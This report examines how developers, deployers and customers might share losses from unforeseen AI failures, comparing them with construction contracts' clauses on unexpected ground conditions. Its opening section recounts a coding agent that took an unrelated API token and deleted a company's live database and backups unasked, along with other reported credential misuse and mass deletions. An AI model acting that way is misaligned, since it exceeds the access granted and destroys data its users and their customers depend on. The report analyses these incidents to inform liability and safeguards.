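# Allocating the cost of unforeseen AI failures among developers, deployers and customers

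## What is an unforeseen AI failure, and who could be made to pay for it?

Firms now let AI systems write code, answer customers and change live computer systems, and the AI sometimes does damage that nobody expected. The loss could fall on the developer, which trained the AI model and offers access to it; the deployer, which built the model into a product; or the customer, who bought the product and used it. It could also fall on an outsider who was harmed by the system and has no contract with any of these firms. Contracts settle part of this in advance and the law settles some of the rest, but much is still unsettled. Eastland (2026), in *Trump’s AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, reported in October that American lawyers have few precedents to go on, even for cases with obvious victims.

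### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS is a small company whose software runs reservations, payments and vehicle tracking for car rental firms. In April 2026 it was using Cursor, an AI coding agent, for a routine job in its staging environment, the copy of a system where programmers test changes. The agent ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 model. Partway through the job, the agent encountered a mismatch in login credentials.

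The company's founder, Jer Crane, described what followed in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. The agent searched for an API token, a password-like string that lets one program send commands to another. It found one in a file unrelated to the job and, though nobody had asked for a deletion, used it to send a delete command to Railway, the cloud provider that hosted PocketOS's data. In nine seconds, the command erased the live database and the backups stored alongside it. The AI Incident Database's *PocketOS* entry dates the deletion to Friday, 24 April.

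On Saturday morning, drivers turned up at rental counters and the rental firms had no record of who they were. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and spent the day helping the firms rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. Railway, which kept separate off-site copies for disasters, later recovered the data. Its chief executive told ABC News that his team restored everything within 30 minutes of connecting with Crane (Leib, 2026, *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*). The lasting damage was therefore much smaller than it first looked. Most of the harm came from an outage of more than 30 hours, and for much of that time, by Crane's account, Railway could not say whether recovery was possible.

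Five parties had some connection to the loss, and they differed a lot in what they controlled and what they knew.

Anthropic trained the model and decided what to tell buyers about it. The Opus 4.6 system card, a technical document released with the model in February, describes behaviour similar to what PocketOS experienced. During internal use, the model needed access to GitHub, a code-hosting service, and found and used another person's token instead of asking for access. In another case, it shut down all of a user's processes when only one seemed broken. The card also reports that Opus 4.6 was more consistently cautious than its predecessor in tests of risky operations, including wiping data volumes. A careful reader would have worried about the model taking credentials but been somewhat reassured about it deleting databases.

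Cursor, the deployer, controlled the product around the model, including which commands the agent could run without a person approving them. Months before the incident, Cursor's *Agent security* documentation warned that terminal commands need approval by default, that users who switch approval off accept the risk, and that the list of pre-approved commands is not a security control. Crane responds that Cursor also advertised "Destructive Guardrails" to protect live systems, and that its users had already reported agents ignoring instructions to stop. Crane does not say in the post whether PocketOS had switched approval off. If it had, the company took a risk that Cursor had described. If it had not, Cursor's default failed, and the argument for Cursor paying is much stronger.

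Railway controlled the delete command, though it is not an AI firm. Abdelwahab gives the company's account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. A person who deleted a volume through Railway's dashboard had 48 hours to undo it, but a program that sent the same order through the API deleted the volume immediately, with no undo. Railway has since given the API the same 48 hours. Crane and Railway disagree about whether the token's access could have been limited. Crane, who had created the token to manage web domains, says that every Railway token carried full powers and that he had no idea this one could delete a database. Abdelwahab says narrower tokens existed, but concedes that Railway's process for creating a token did not make the choice obvious and that the easiest path produced a token with more access than the work required.

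PocketOS, the customer, controlled what the agent could reach. It had left a powerful token on a machine where the agent was working, and its only recent backups were stored in the same place as the data. Crane says he did not know about the backups' location either, though Railway's documentation mentioned it. Baba Aissa (2026), in *« C'est entièrement la faute de ce type »* ("It's entirely this guy's fault"), reported that much of the online reaction went against Crane. That verdict seems too quick, given that Railway rewrote its delete command within days.

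The rental firms had no control over any of this and no way of knowing about it. They had a contract with PocketOS but not with Cursor, Anthropic or Railway. The driver at the counter had only a booking with a rental firm, and no dealings with anyone who had chosen, sold or hosted the AI agent.

As far as anyone has reported, PocketOS and the rental firms bore the loss themselves. PocketOS did the repair work, and the rental firms lost a weekend. Crane wrote that he had contacted lawyers, but no lawsuit or payment has been reported since. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) noted that neither Cursor nor Anthropic had commented on its part in the incident.

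(A warning about words. The EU's AI Act uses "deployer" for a professional user of an AI system, which here would be PocketOS. In this report a deployer is the firm that builds the model into a product and offers it to others, so Cursor.)

### Four kinds of failure

People call an event like this "unforeseen", but the word covers situations that have little in common. It helps to sort failures by who knew, or could have known, before the contract:

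1. A firm knew of the failure and disclosed it.
2. A firm knew of it and kept quiet.
3. No firm knew, but reasonable testing would have found it.
4. No competent expert could have predicted it with the information available.

A disclosed failure is not unforeseen. The buyer was warned and could refuse the product, ask for a lower price or take precautions, so there is a fair case for leaving the loss with the buyer. But that case depends on the warning being specific and reaching somebody who could act on it. A paragraph deep inside a system card gives little notice to a small software company and none to a car rental firm. Warning the customer also does nothing for an outsider who is later hurt.

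The other three are all unforeseen in the sense that matters for a contract: the bargain did not take them into account.

The strongest reason to make a firm pay is that it knew about a defect and did not disclose it. Only a firm that knew could have warned anyone, and if it does not have to pay, it profits from keeping quiet. Nothing public suggests that any company in the PocketOS chain hid a known defect. But it is not always clear whether a firm has disclosed a problem. In *Critical incident*, a thread on Cursor's user forum about an agent that deleted a user's documents folder, a reply calls destructive commands outside the project folder "a known issue". A firm has disclosed a problem only weakly if it admits it to one complaining user on a forum but says little about it to prospective buyers.

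When testing would have caught a failure, the complaint is that the firm saved the cost of the test and left somebody else to bear the result. Charging the firm for the loss gives it a reason to test next time, but only if the test was worth doing, and no firm can test everything. Anthropic's automated audit of Opus 4.6 used around 100,000 model queries built from about 750 starting scenarios, and Anthropic wrote that at this scale it was "guaranteed to miss some very rare failures". If a failure occurs once in a million queries, and each query is independent, the audit had about a 10% chance of producing it at least once. Over a hundred million queries in real use, the failure would happen about a hundred times. Whether the developer should have run ten million test queries instead depends on what they cost and how bad the failure is.

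Whether a failure could have been foreseen also depends on the quality of the tests. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) warns that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so testing before release can miss dangerous capabilities. A good test that would have revealed a failure in an older model may therefore miss it in a newer one.

The remaining kind of failure is one no expert could have predicted. Nobody did anything wrong, so a payment cannot be justified as a penalty for carelessness. It may be justified instead because one party can spread the loss over thousands of customers, earns most of the profit from the risky activity, or is best placed to learn from the failure and fix the product. Somebody may also be able to limit the damage without predicting its cause. For example, the risk of a fire or a typing mistake was reason enough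 for PocketOS to keep a copy of its database with a second provider, whether or not it could foresee a rogue agent. Somebody also has to bear the residual risk, which is the risk that remains after every worthwhile precaution.

Whether a failure counts as unforeseen depends on how specifically it is described, so a party that wants to avoid paying will describe it in as much detail as it can, while a party that wants to be paid will keep the description broad. Probably nobody predicted that an agent would pick up a domain-management token from an unrelated file and use it on an old Railway endpoint that lacked the usual delay. It was much easier to predict that a coding agent with broad access might one day delete something important. By Crane's account, Railway's chief executive first said that this "shouldn't be possible" and that the company had tests for it. He later told ABC News that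 the planned platform improvements were already in development before the incident. Both remarks suggest that Railway had thought about this kind of accident in general, even if it hadn't anticipated the way this one happened.

On the public evidence, then, the PocketOS deletion looks like a mixture of disclosed risk and risk that ordinary checking would have found. Anthropic had reported the model taking credentials, Cursor had warned about unapproved commands, and somebody at Railway or PocketOS could have discovered what the token was able to do by trying it on a dummy volume. Very little of it was beyond prediction. (The agent's own "confession", which most of the press coverage quoted, does not help here. It is text that the model produced afterwards when Crane asked for an explanation, and it is no evidence of what any of the firms knew.)

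Foreseeability also changes over time, and a surprise in April may be an ordinary hazard by autumn. In September, Fadilpašić (2026) reported in *'I broke something'* that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* describes an agent that wiped a finished season from a production server. A company that signs a contract for a coding agent today would struggle to argue that a mass deletion was unforeseeable.

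### Two questions about the bill

"Who should pay?" can mean who must compensate the victim or how the firms then divide the cost among themselves. These two questions can, and often should, have different answers.

A victim's claim will usually rest on one of two legal standards, negligence or strict liability. Negligence makes a party liable for harm it caused by failing to take reasonable care, so the victim has to show what a careful firm would have done differently. Strict liability makes a party liable for harm it caused even if it took reasonable care. The difference matters most when no expert could have predicted the failure. The victim will then usually get nothing under negligence but may still recover damages under strict liability, unless the law allows the firm a defence for defects that nobody could have discovered.

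Between the firms, contracts matter more. An indemnity is a promise to cover another party's loss from a stated cause. For example, Cursor might promise to repay a customer for claims that arise from a defect in its agent. A liability cap limits what one party can owe another, often to far less than the possible damage. Recourse is the right of a party that has paid a victim to recover some or all of the money from others who were responsible.

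Suppose, using invented figures, that a rental firm lost $10,000 of business that Saturday and successfully claimed it from PocketOS. PocketOS then seeks recourse, and a court would put 40% of the responsibility on Railway, 30% on Cursor and 30% on PocketOS itself. PocketOS should recover $7,000 and bear the remaining $3,000. If its contract with Cursor caps Cursor's liability at $1,000, PocketOS recovers $4,000 from Railway and $1,000 from Cursor, and bears $5,000. The cap shifts $2,000 of the loss from Cursor to PocketOS, but the rental firm still receives its full $10,000, provided PocketOS has the money to pay.

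If it did not, the way the firms divided liability would hurt the victim after all, because the small company that dealt with the victim would go bankrupt while the larger companies behind it relied on their liability caps. If PocketOS's terms had validly excluded claims for lost business, the rental firm would have had no claim against PocketOS and would probably have borne the whole $10,000 loss itself.

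Who compensates the victim and who finally bears the cost are separate questions. A victim needs a payer who is easy to identify and has money, and should not have to work out whether the model, the product or the cloud service failed. The firms have the logs, contracts and engineers, so they can argue about that among themselves. It is therefore consistent to say that a deployer should compensate an injured outsider at once and that the developer should end up bearing most of the cost.

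### Why look at builders' contracts?

A contractor who agrees to dig a foundation for a fixed price has usually seen the results of a few test borings but not the ground between them. If the digging turns up rock or water, the work costs more than the price allowed for, and the contractor and owner have to settle who pays the difference. The building trade has standard terms for this, called differing site conditions clauses, and has long argued about them.

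Buyers and sellers of AI products are in a similar position. They agree a price after tests that sample a small part of what the system will meet in use, and more testing costs money, as more borings do. One side often knows more than the other, and a seller who has to bear the cost of every unforeseen failure will charge for failures that never happen. The comparison is weaker in other ways, because nobody made the ground and it does not change after the survey, whereas Anthropic made Opus 4.6 and PocketOS chose what to connect it to. But builders also have to price work before anyone knows what the ground is like, and they have decades of experience with what happens when a contract states the parties' assumptions about the ground and those assumptions prove wrong.

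## How do construction contracts divide the cost of ground that nobody foresaw?

If a contractor working for a fixed price strikes rock and nothing in the contract covers it, the contractor pays. The US government, however, has taken on that cost for about a century, mainly because it expected lower bids in return. Other standard contracts divide the cost differently, depending on what a sensible bidder should have expected.

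### A fixed price covers surprises

The leading English case arose when the City of London replaced Blackfriars Bridge. The City's specification called for wrought iron caissons, large boxes that were to form the foundations of the piers. The caissons proved useless, the City changed the plan, and the contractor, Thorn, lost time and labour. The House of Lords rejected Thorn's argument that an owner who issues a specification implicitly promises that a builder can follow it. According to the summary *Thorn v Mayor and Commonality of London* (1876), Lord Chelmsford thought "common prudence" obliged a contractor to find out before bidding whether every part of the work was practicable. The City had described its plans only as "believed to be correct". isurv's *Thorn v London Corp* reports that the Lords left it to the contractor to demand an express warranty or investigate for itself.

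Lord Cairns allowed a narrow exception for extra work so peculiar and unexpected that it fell outside the contract. The contractor could refuse to do such work, or do it and claim a reasonable sum. Otherwise, the contractor was held to the agreed price. Thorn's problem was a bad design and had little to do with the ground, but this makes the rule look even harsher, because an owner who does not guarantee even its own drawings would certainly not be responsible for the condition of the soil.

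American law began from the same position. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Spearin* (1918), Justice Brandeis wrote that a builder who agrees to do work that can be done for a fixed sum gets no extra pay for unforeseen difficulties, and ordinarily bears the risk of the soil sinking. Spearin, who had agreed to build a dry dock at the Brooklyn Navy Yard for $757,800, won anyway. A brick sewer crossed the site, and the government's plans specified where and how to rebuild it. He followed them, and the government accepted the work. About a year later, heavy rain coincided with a high tide, and the new sewer burst and flooded the excavation. The cause was a dam in a connecting sewer, which was not on any of the drawings and which neither side had known about.

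The court held that by prescribing the sewer's dimensions, material and location, the government had implicitly warranted that the sewer would be adequate. The usual clauses requiring bidders to visit the site and check the plans did not cancel that warranty. Restoring the sewer would have cost an estimated $3,875, but the government refused to accept responsibility. After corresponding with Spearin for fifteen months, it cancelled the contract and ended up owing him $141,180.86, including payment for his completed work and lost profit.

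Brandeis's rule seems better than the one in Thorn. The government chose the sewer and Spearin had no say in it, so it makes sense for the government to answer for the choice, even though its officials didn't know about the dam either. But the rule only helps a contractor who can point to a flaw in the owner's plans. One who hits rock under a sound design still gets only the fixed price. The textbook chapter *Differing Site Conditions* explains that without a special clause, such a contractor has to sue for breach of contract and prove that the owner misrepresented the site or hid what it knew. An owner who was honestly mistaken, or who had never examined the site, would usually win.

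### Why the US government took the risk back

Contractors could protect themselves from the old rule by charging more. Smith, McWhorter and Dale point out in *Differing Site Conditions* that the bidding period rarely leaves time for a contractor to drill its own test holes. Bidders therefore added a contingency, a sum to cover possible problems, which the owner paid whether or not the problems occurred. Contractors could also decline to bid. Collins and Zack (2014), in *Changing Trend in Risk Allocation*, warn that when good contractors do this, the owner is left choosing among less experienced ones. The old rule didn't spare owners from disputes either. *Managing the Risk of Subsurface Site Conditions* notes that a contractor who meets bad ground will probably file a claim whatever the contract says, on theories such as mutual mistake or defective specifications.

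The government responded with a clause that promised to pay for bad ground if it appeared. *Differing Site Conditions Clause* (2022), a chapter in guidelines from the American Society of Civil Engineers, dates the first standard version to 22 November 1921. According to Cheney and Muñoz's *Geotechnical Differing Site Conditions* (1996), a guide for the Federal Highway Administration, in 1926 a federal board required such a clause in all federal construction contracts. At first the clause applied only where the ground differed from what the contract had indicated. In 1935 the government extended it to unusual ground that the contract did not mention. It has hardly changed since, except that it was renamed from "Changed Conditions" to "Differing Site Conditions" in 1963.

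### The federal clause, step by step

The current version, *Differing Site Conditions* (1984), is clause 52.236-2 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the US government's rulebook for purchasing. It is four short paragraphs long, and much of private American construction uses a similar clause.

The clause covers two types of condition. Type I is a subsurface or hidden physical condition that differs materially from what the contract indicated. Type II is an unknown and unusual physical condition that differs materially from what builders ordinarily encounter in that kind of work.

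Cheney and Muñoz use a boulder to explain the difference between Type I and Type II conditions. A highway agency wants a maintenance building among sand dunes. Its plans include four test borings, one at each corner of the building, and all of them show fine sand to the full depth. The contractor, who has bid a lump sum for digging the basement, hits a boulder measuring 10 by 10 by 5 metres and has to blast it out. This is a Type I condition because the contract indicated sand. If the plans had contained no subsurface information, the same boulder would be a Type II condition, because nobody who knew the local geology would have expected it and a site visit would not have revealed it.

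Type II claims are harder to win because the contractor first has to prove what conditions would have been normal. In a Type I claim, the contract largely establishes what to expect. If the owner's borings showed only sand, the owner cannot easily defeat a claim over boulders by arguing that everybody knows they exist. The condition also has to be physical, which rules out strikes, price rises and new regulations, and courts have excluded the weather as well. The difference must also be significant, and the National Academies' *Geotechnical Information Practices in Design-Build Projects* (2012) describes the practical test as whether the condition creates more work than one would normally expect or requires a different method.

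Once the contractor finds such a condition, it must promptly tell the government's contracting officer in writing, before disturbing it. The officer can then check that the condition is real and, just as importantly, decide what to do about it, perhaps by redesigning the foundation or moving it. A contractor who blasts before giving notice destroys the evidence and chooses a remedy at the government's expense. Formally, a contractor who gives no notice gets no adjustment, although the officer can extend the deadline. In practice, according to the textbook chapter, tribunals usually allow the claim if the missing notice made no difference to the government.

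The contracting officer must then investigate promptly. If the condition differs materially and changes the cost or time of the work, the contractor and the government modify the contract with an equitable adjustment, even if neither side did anything wrong. The adjustment also covers parts of the job that the condition did not directly affect. For example, if a month of blasting in the basement pushes the roofing into winter, the adjustment can include the extra cost of winter roofing. The version for federally funded highways is slightly narrower. It excludes anticipated profits, and states may leave out effects on unchanged work.

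The price can go down as well as up. An owner who paid for rock excavation when the ground was actually soft earth is entitled to some of the money back, which Collins and Zack call a "reverse" claim. The textbook chapter says that most, if not all, adjustments go upward. This is probably because the contractor does the digging and has little reason to report ground that is easier to dig than expected. After final payment, the contractor can claim nothing more under the clause.

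### How hard does a bidder have to look?

Bidders also have a duty to investigate the site. Under a companion clause, FAR 52.236-3, the contractor acknowledges that it has investigated the general and local conditions. It also acknowledges that it has learned what it reasonably could about the materials below the surface from a site inspection, the government's exploratory work and the drawings. As the National Academies explain, a contractor who could have discovered the problem through a reasonable inspection cannot claim that it was a surprise.

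The duty to inspect the site conflicts with the promise to pay for surprises. If the duty is strict enough, the bidder should have found every condition, and the promise is worth nothing. In *Foster Construction C. A. v. United States* (1970), the Court of Claims had to decide how much the duty required of bidders.

The case concerned a bridge over the Terraba River in Costa Rica, priced at $1,087,560. The plans required the builders to place all concrete "in the dry", meaning in an excavation pumped clear of water. The plans did not provide for a seal, a plug of special concrete that builders pour underwater when pumps cannot remove the water. At three of the six piers the builders met loose soil and far more water than they expected, and at two of those three the pumps could not keep up. The builders claimed $1,417,923, more than the price of the bridge.

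The government mainly argued that anyone looking at such a turbulent river would realise its bed was a jumble, so test borings some distance from the piers proved little. One of its experts estimated that the studies bidders should have done would have cost about $6,000 and taken ten days. Another thought there had been no time for exploratory borings. Bidders had toured the site on 10 May and had to submit their prices by 1 June.

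David Schwartz, the trial commissioner who wrote the main opinion, held that bidders had to learn what they could from a site visit and simple inquiries, but did not have to hire geologists. He reasoned that without dependable information, each bidder either drills its own holes or adds a contingency, and both raise the price. So the government drills once, shows everyone the results, and promises an adjustment if the ground turns out to be different. When the clause works properly, contractors have "no windfalls and no disasters". But if a tribunal blames a bidder for trusting the government's borings, later bidders will stop trusting them and go back to adding contingencies.

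The $6,000 study would have cost far less than the $1.4 million claim, so somebody should probably have commissioned it. But if five bidders had each done so, they would have spent $30,000 to learn the same thing, and four of them would have lost the job. The government could have commissioned it once, in the two years between drilling its holes and asking for bids. Its designer also testified that he left the seals, at $40,000 each, out of the plans partly so that the contractor would try to manage without them, which makes it hard to sympathise with the government's argument that the bidders should have expected water.

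(The full court agreed with Schwartz's general reasoning but decided the case on narrower grounds. It held that the instruction to work in the dry, the absence of any seal and a note about the ground's bearing strength were enough to "indicate" firm, fairly watertight ground. It therefore never ruled on whether those particular borings did.)

Owners have also tried to get out of the promise by disclaiming their data. The drawings in Foster carried a note that the government took no responsibility for the accuracy of its borings, but Schwartz said that even an unmistakable disclaimer does not stop bidders from relying on the data. According to Collins and Zack, judges will not let owners collect the lower bids and then take back the protection that produced them. If a contract has a disclaimer but no differing site conditions clause, the contractor is in a much weaker position, because courts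 will generally enforce the disclaimer unless the owner withheld relevant information.

Later federal decisions have also been less generous to contractors than Foster. Ward & Berry's *Differing Site Conditions*, a law firm's guide, quotes a 2007 ruling that requires a contractor making a Type I claim to show that it relied on its reading of the contract and that the condition was not reasonably foreseeable from all the information available when it bid. Schwartz had treated the contract's indications as almost all that mattered. Collins and Zack think such rulings have slowly been moving risk back to contractors.

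### What the clause does to the price

Suppose a $20 million job has a 10% chance of hitting rock, which would add $5 million to the cost, or $0.5 million on average. If the contractor has to bear that risk, a cautious bidder might add $1 million to the price. Charging twice the average cost is reasonable, because the bidder would still be $4 million short if the rock appeared.

| What the owner pays | No rock (90%) | Rock (10%) | Average |
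|---|---|---|---|
| Contractor bears the risk and adds $1m | $21m | $21m | $21m |
| Owner bears the risk under the clause | $20m | $25m | $20.5m |
| Owner bears the risk, but the bidder still adds $0.5m | $20.5m | $25.5m | $21m |

The clause saves the owner half a million dollars on average. It also removes the risk that the winning bidder added nothing to its price to cover rock. Owners tend to pick low bids, so without a clause they tend to pick the contractor that adds the least for that risk. That contractor does well nine times out of ten. The tenth time, it faces a $5 million bill on a job that might have earned it $1 million. If it goes bankrupt, the owner is left with a half-dug hole and must find a second contractor, who will know about the rock and charge for it.

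Whether an owner should want this trade depends a lot on how often it builds. A government with 100 such jobs would pay $2.1 billion if contractors bore the risk and an average of $2.05 billion under the clause. The clause would cost it more only if more than 20 of the jobs hit rock, and the chance of that is under one in a thousand if the sites are independent. A company that builds only one headquarters would face a 10% chance of an extra $5 million bill under the clause, and could sensibly prefer to pay a fixed $21 million.

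The saving depends on two assumptions. One is that rock costs the same whoever pays for it. A contractor may not look as hard for a cheap way through when the owner is paying. In this example, the average saving disappears if the clause makes the contractor careless enough to double the cost of the rock to $10 million. That risk is a good reason for the rules on notice and investigation, which let the owner control the spending.

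The other assumption is that bidders believe the promise. If they think a tribunal may reject a fair claim, they will keep some contingency in the price, and the owner pays for the rock twice. In the table's last row, only $0.5 million of leftover contingency wipes out the benefit. Collins and Zack quote the same worry from the legal literature, that a contractor who cannot predict how a court will read the contract may sensibly keep padding its bid. An unpredictable clause could therefore be worse for the owner than a harsh one, because the owner carries the risk without getting the discount.

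Some American owners leave this risk with the contractor. ConsensusDocs' *He Chose Poorly* describes current contracts that give no relief for differing site conditions, and some make the contractor accept the site "as it is". But the Code of Federal Regulations' *Standardized changed condition clauses* still requires a differing site conditions clause in most federally funded highway construction projects. Roads & Bridges' *Clause awareness* explains that a state may drop or reword the clause only if its own law provides for it.

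In all of these contracts, the buyer is the owner, who supplies the ground. When a firm sells an AI system, the seller supplies much of what is uncertain, so the American argument for making the owner pay does not apply to the AI customer.

### What would an experienced contractor have expected?

Outside the United States, many large projects use contracts from FIDIC, the International Federation of Consulting Engineers. Its Red Book covers works designed by the owner. Sub-clause 4.12 lets the contractor recover extra time and cost, but not profit, for "unforeseeable" physical conditions. The 2017 edition defines these as conditions that an experienced contractor could not reasonably have foreseen 28 days before the deadline for bids. Like the American clause, it excludes weather at the site, but it treats ground that was better than expected differently. Savings from such ground elsewhere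 on the job can reduce the contractor's claim but cannot reduce the price below the original.

The FIDIC test is awkward to apply because a risk can be both foreseeable and unlikely. Any experienced contractor could foresee rock in the $20 million example, since there was a 10% chance of it, so a strict reading would leave the whole $5 million with the contractor. An adjudicator who read the test more leniently would ask whether a sensible bidder would have planned for the rock, and might decide differently.

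NEC4, a family of contracts common in British public works, deals with this more directly by using a test of probability. Under clause 60.1(12), the contractor gets relief if an experienced contractor would have judged the condition, at the date of the contract, so unlikely that it would have been unreasonable to allow for it. The clause doesn't give a percentage, and two engineers could disagree in good faith about whether 10% is small enough. But they would at least be arguing about the right question, which is whether the price should already have included money for the rock.

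Under NEC4, the owner also pays only for the difference between the ground encountered and what the contractor should have expected. If the contractor should have allowed $1 million for rock, and the rock costs $5 million to deal with, the adjustment starts from the $4 million difference. The contract lists what the contractor is assumed to have considered, including the site information, the public sources it refers to and whatever a visual inspection would show. If the site information contradicts itself, the contractor may assume the version that makes the work easier, and the owner bears the extra cost if that version is wrong.

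FIDIC's Silver Book instead puts the risk of unforeseen ground on the contractor. It is for turnkey projects, in which one contractor designs and builds a complete working plant, often for an owner whose lenders want a firm price. The contractor accepts responsibility for having foreseen all difficulties, and the price does not change if it missed some. This is close to the rule in Thorn, though here the contractor knows it is accepting the risk. FIDIC advises against using the Silver Book where bidders lack the time or information to check the owner's requirements, or where the job involves substantial work underground, as a tunnel does.

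The dune boulder shows how much these tests differ. Suppose the contract's borings show only sand, but a published geological survey, which the owner did not supply, mentions occasional large boulders in the district.

| Contract | What it measures the surprise against | Who probably pays for the boulder |
|---|---|---|
| FAR, Type I | What the contract indicated, read with the other information available to the bidder | The owner, unless a tribunal thinks the bidder should have known of the survey |
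| FAR, Type II (if the plans had shown no borings) | The contract documents, a site inspection and the general experience of a contractor in the area | The contractor, if local builders know about the boulders |
| FIDIC Red Book | What an experienced contractor could reasonably have foreseen shortly before bidding | Uncertain, and the survey helps the owner |
| NEC4 | How likely an experienced contractor would have thought it | The owner, if "occasionally" means rarely enough |
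| FIDIC Silver Book | Nothing, because the contractor accepts that it foresaw everything | The contractor |

### Writing the expectation down

Every test in the table except the Silver Book's depends partly on what a reasonable bidder would have thought, and people argue about this after the unexpected ground has been found and a lot of money is at stake. Parties can try to settle the matter beforehand with a geotechnical baseline report, which is written for the contract and states what ground they are to assume. According to ASCE, one of its primary purposes is to help the parties administer a differing site conditions clause. Cheney and Muñoz described an early form of the report, the geotechnical design summary report, which highway agencies often made a legal part of the contract on their most complex projects.

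A boring log records what came out of one hole, so each bidder has to work out what lies between the holes. A good baseline report gives bidders a specific quantity to price, such as ten boulders more than a metre across. If the contractor meets fifteen, the owner pays for the extra five. The parties can settle this by counting boulders, without having to decide what an experienced contractor would have inferred from the logs.

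The owner can set the baseline to suit its appetite for risk, even if another number would be a better forecast. Suppose each boulder costs $20,000 to remove and 15 turn up. With a baseline of 10, bids include $200,000 for boulders and the owner pays another $100,000 for the extra five, or $300,000 altogether. With a baseline of 20, bids include $400,000 and the contractor has no claim, so the owner pays $100,000 more than the boulders cost, unless the contract lets it claim back the missing five. A high baseline works like a contingency that everyone can see, while a low one makes the bids look cheap but brings more claims later.

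FIDIC's Emerald Book, published in 2019 with the International Tunnelling and Underground Space Association, is a contract for tunnels and other underground works built around this idea. It treats ground conditions as foreseeable if they fall within the baseline report and unforeseeable if they don't, regardless of what a geologist might have predicted. It also adjusts payment and time for excavating and lining the tunnel according to the ground the contractor meets. The owner therefore bears most of the risk of bad ground, and the contractor bears the risk of digging more slowly or expensively than it promised for that kind of ground.

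This is the clearest of the tests, but it works only if the parties can measure the baseline. If a report tells bidders to expect "occasional boulders", the parties will still argue about what "occasional" means. Somebody also has to think in advance of which properties need a baseline. The textbook chapter describes a Boston Harbor project where tunnellers bored through rock that the contract documents had identified correctly, but for a stretch it came out like wet concrete and clogged the conveyors. A baseline for the type of rock would have shown no difference. The contractor needed either a baseline for how the rock behaved once the machine had cut it or a Type II clause to cover conditions nobody had thought to write down.

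## What have disputes and project records shown about these clauses?

Most court cases about unforeseen ground conditions depend on what the owner told contractors before they bid. The owner has usually supplied some information, warned bidders not to rely on it too heavily, and later argued that the contractor should have known better. Judges have sided with owners in some cases and contractors in others. Project records are also useful because they include the surprises that owners and contractors settled without going to court, which are far more common.

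### The Navy's soil report

In *Metcalf Construction Company, Inc. v. United States* (Federal Circuit, 2014), a contractor agreed to design and build housing at a Marine Corps base in Hawaii, a job that grew to 212 homes for just under $50 million. Before asking for bids, the government had commissioned a report that rated the soil's potential to expand as "slight". The rating affected the price because soil that swells when wet can crack a concrete foundation.

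The Navy told bidders that the report's requirements were "for preliminary information only", and the contract required Metcalf to investigate the soil itself after winning the job. But the contract also included the standard federal clause, and the government told bidders in a written set of questions and answers that it would handle "a major disparity" from the report by change order (an agreed amendment to the contract).

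Metcalf hired soil engineers in January 2003. Five months later they rated the swelling potential "moderate to high", and Metcalf told the Navy within days. For about a year afterwards, Metcalf argued for following its engineers' recommendations, while the Navy generally insisted on the original requirements. By mid-2004 Metcalf had decided that waiting cost too much, and it began digging out and replacing the soil, knowing that no contract modification covered the work.

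In August 2004 the Navy found no material difference between the two soil assessments. It still paid about $14,000 for more soil tests and let Metcalf build two prototype homes to the engineers' recommendations for an extra $56,640. By then Metcalf was about 200 days behind schedule, and it switched to a more expensive type of concrete to catch up. Metcalf put the total cost of the soil problem at more than $4.8 million.

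The soil also contained more chlordane, a chemical contaminant, than the Navy had told bidders to expect. The Navy handled this better. It decided that the safe level was higher than it had stated, treated all but one spot as safe, and gave Metcalf 286 extra days and $1,493,103. Metcalf wanted another $500,000. Metcalf said the whole project cost it about $76 million, while the government paid it less than $50 million.

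The trial court mostly sided with the Navy. It reasoned that Metcalf could rely on the government's report when bidding but not when building, because Metcalf had to test the soil for itself. The court found that the Navy had broken the clause by failing to investigate the soil promptly, but it awarded nothing for this because it blamed the late finish mainly on the chlordane. The court charged Metcalf for finishing late, credited it for a delay the Navy had caused at the start, and ordered it to pay a net $2.4 million.

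The trial court's distinction between bidding and building doesn't make much sense, because the contractor sets its fixed price when it bids. If the contractor has to absorb the cost when the report is wrong, it was never really entitled to rely on the report.

The Federal Circuit, which hears appeals in contract claims against the US government, rejected the distinction. It held that a duty to check the soil after signing was not a warning to Metcalf that it bore the risk of errors in what the government had said before signing. The word "preliminary" meant that the information might change, not that Metcalf would pay if it did. The judges also relied on a long-standing presumption against reading contracts as broad disclaimers of liability for changed conditions. An owner might still be able to shift the risk, but only in much plainer terms.

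The ruling came more than ten years after Metcalf reported the soil, and it did not award the company any money. The appeal court threw out the $2.4 million judgment and sent Metcalf's only surviving claim, that the Navy had breached its duty of good faith and fair dealing, back to the trial court to reconsider under a broader standard.

The case shows a weakness in the federal clause, which depends on the owner responding promptly to the contractor's notice. Metcalf gave notice almost immediately, as the clause requires, and the appeal court sided with the company about who had taken the risk. But when the owner doesn't respond promptly, the contractor can either wait, which costs money, or carry on without knowing whether anyone will reimburse it.

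### Contaminated soil in Gibraltar

The Spanish contractor Obrascon Huarte Lain (OHL) made a similar argument about an owner's estimate and lost. It had agreed to build a road and a tunnel beneath the runway of Gibraltar's airport. King & Spalding's *Obrascon Huarte Lain SA v Her Majesty's Attorney General for Gibraltar* (2014) describes OHL as the lowest bidder. The contract was an amended version of FIDIC's Yellow Book, under which the contractor designs and builds the project. It used much the same "experienced contractor" test as the Red Book.

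Glover recounts in *Unforeseeable ground conditions and proceeding regularly and diligently* that soldiers had used the site for centuries and that aircraft had since added fuel and de-icing chemicals to the soil. In 2008, bidders received a study that described this history and included a plan showing an old rifle range where the tunnel was to go. They also received an environmental statement that estimated the contaminated soil at 10,000 cubic metres. The court later preferred a calculation that put the actual amount at 15,243 cubic metres, 52% more.

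OHL argued that it could not have foreseen the excess. Mr Justice Akenhead disagreed in 2014, accepting an expert's opinion that an experienced contractor would not have "slavishly" adopted the 10,000 figure and would have allowed for about 15,000. The Court of Appeal upheld him in 2015. Lord Justice Jackson wrote that a contractor "cannot simply accept someone else's interpretation of the data". The contract also made OHL responsible for interpreting the information it received. Glover reports that the court thought OHL should have provided for a possible worst case.

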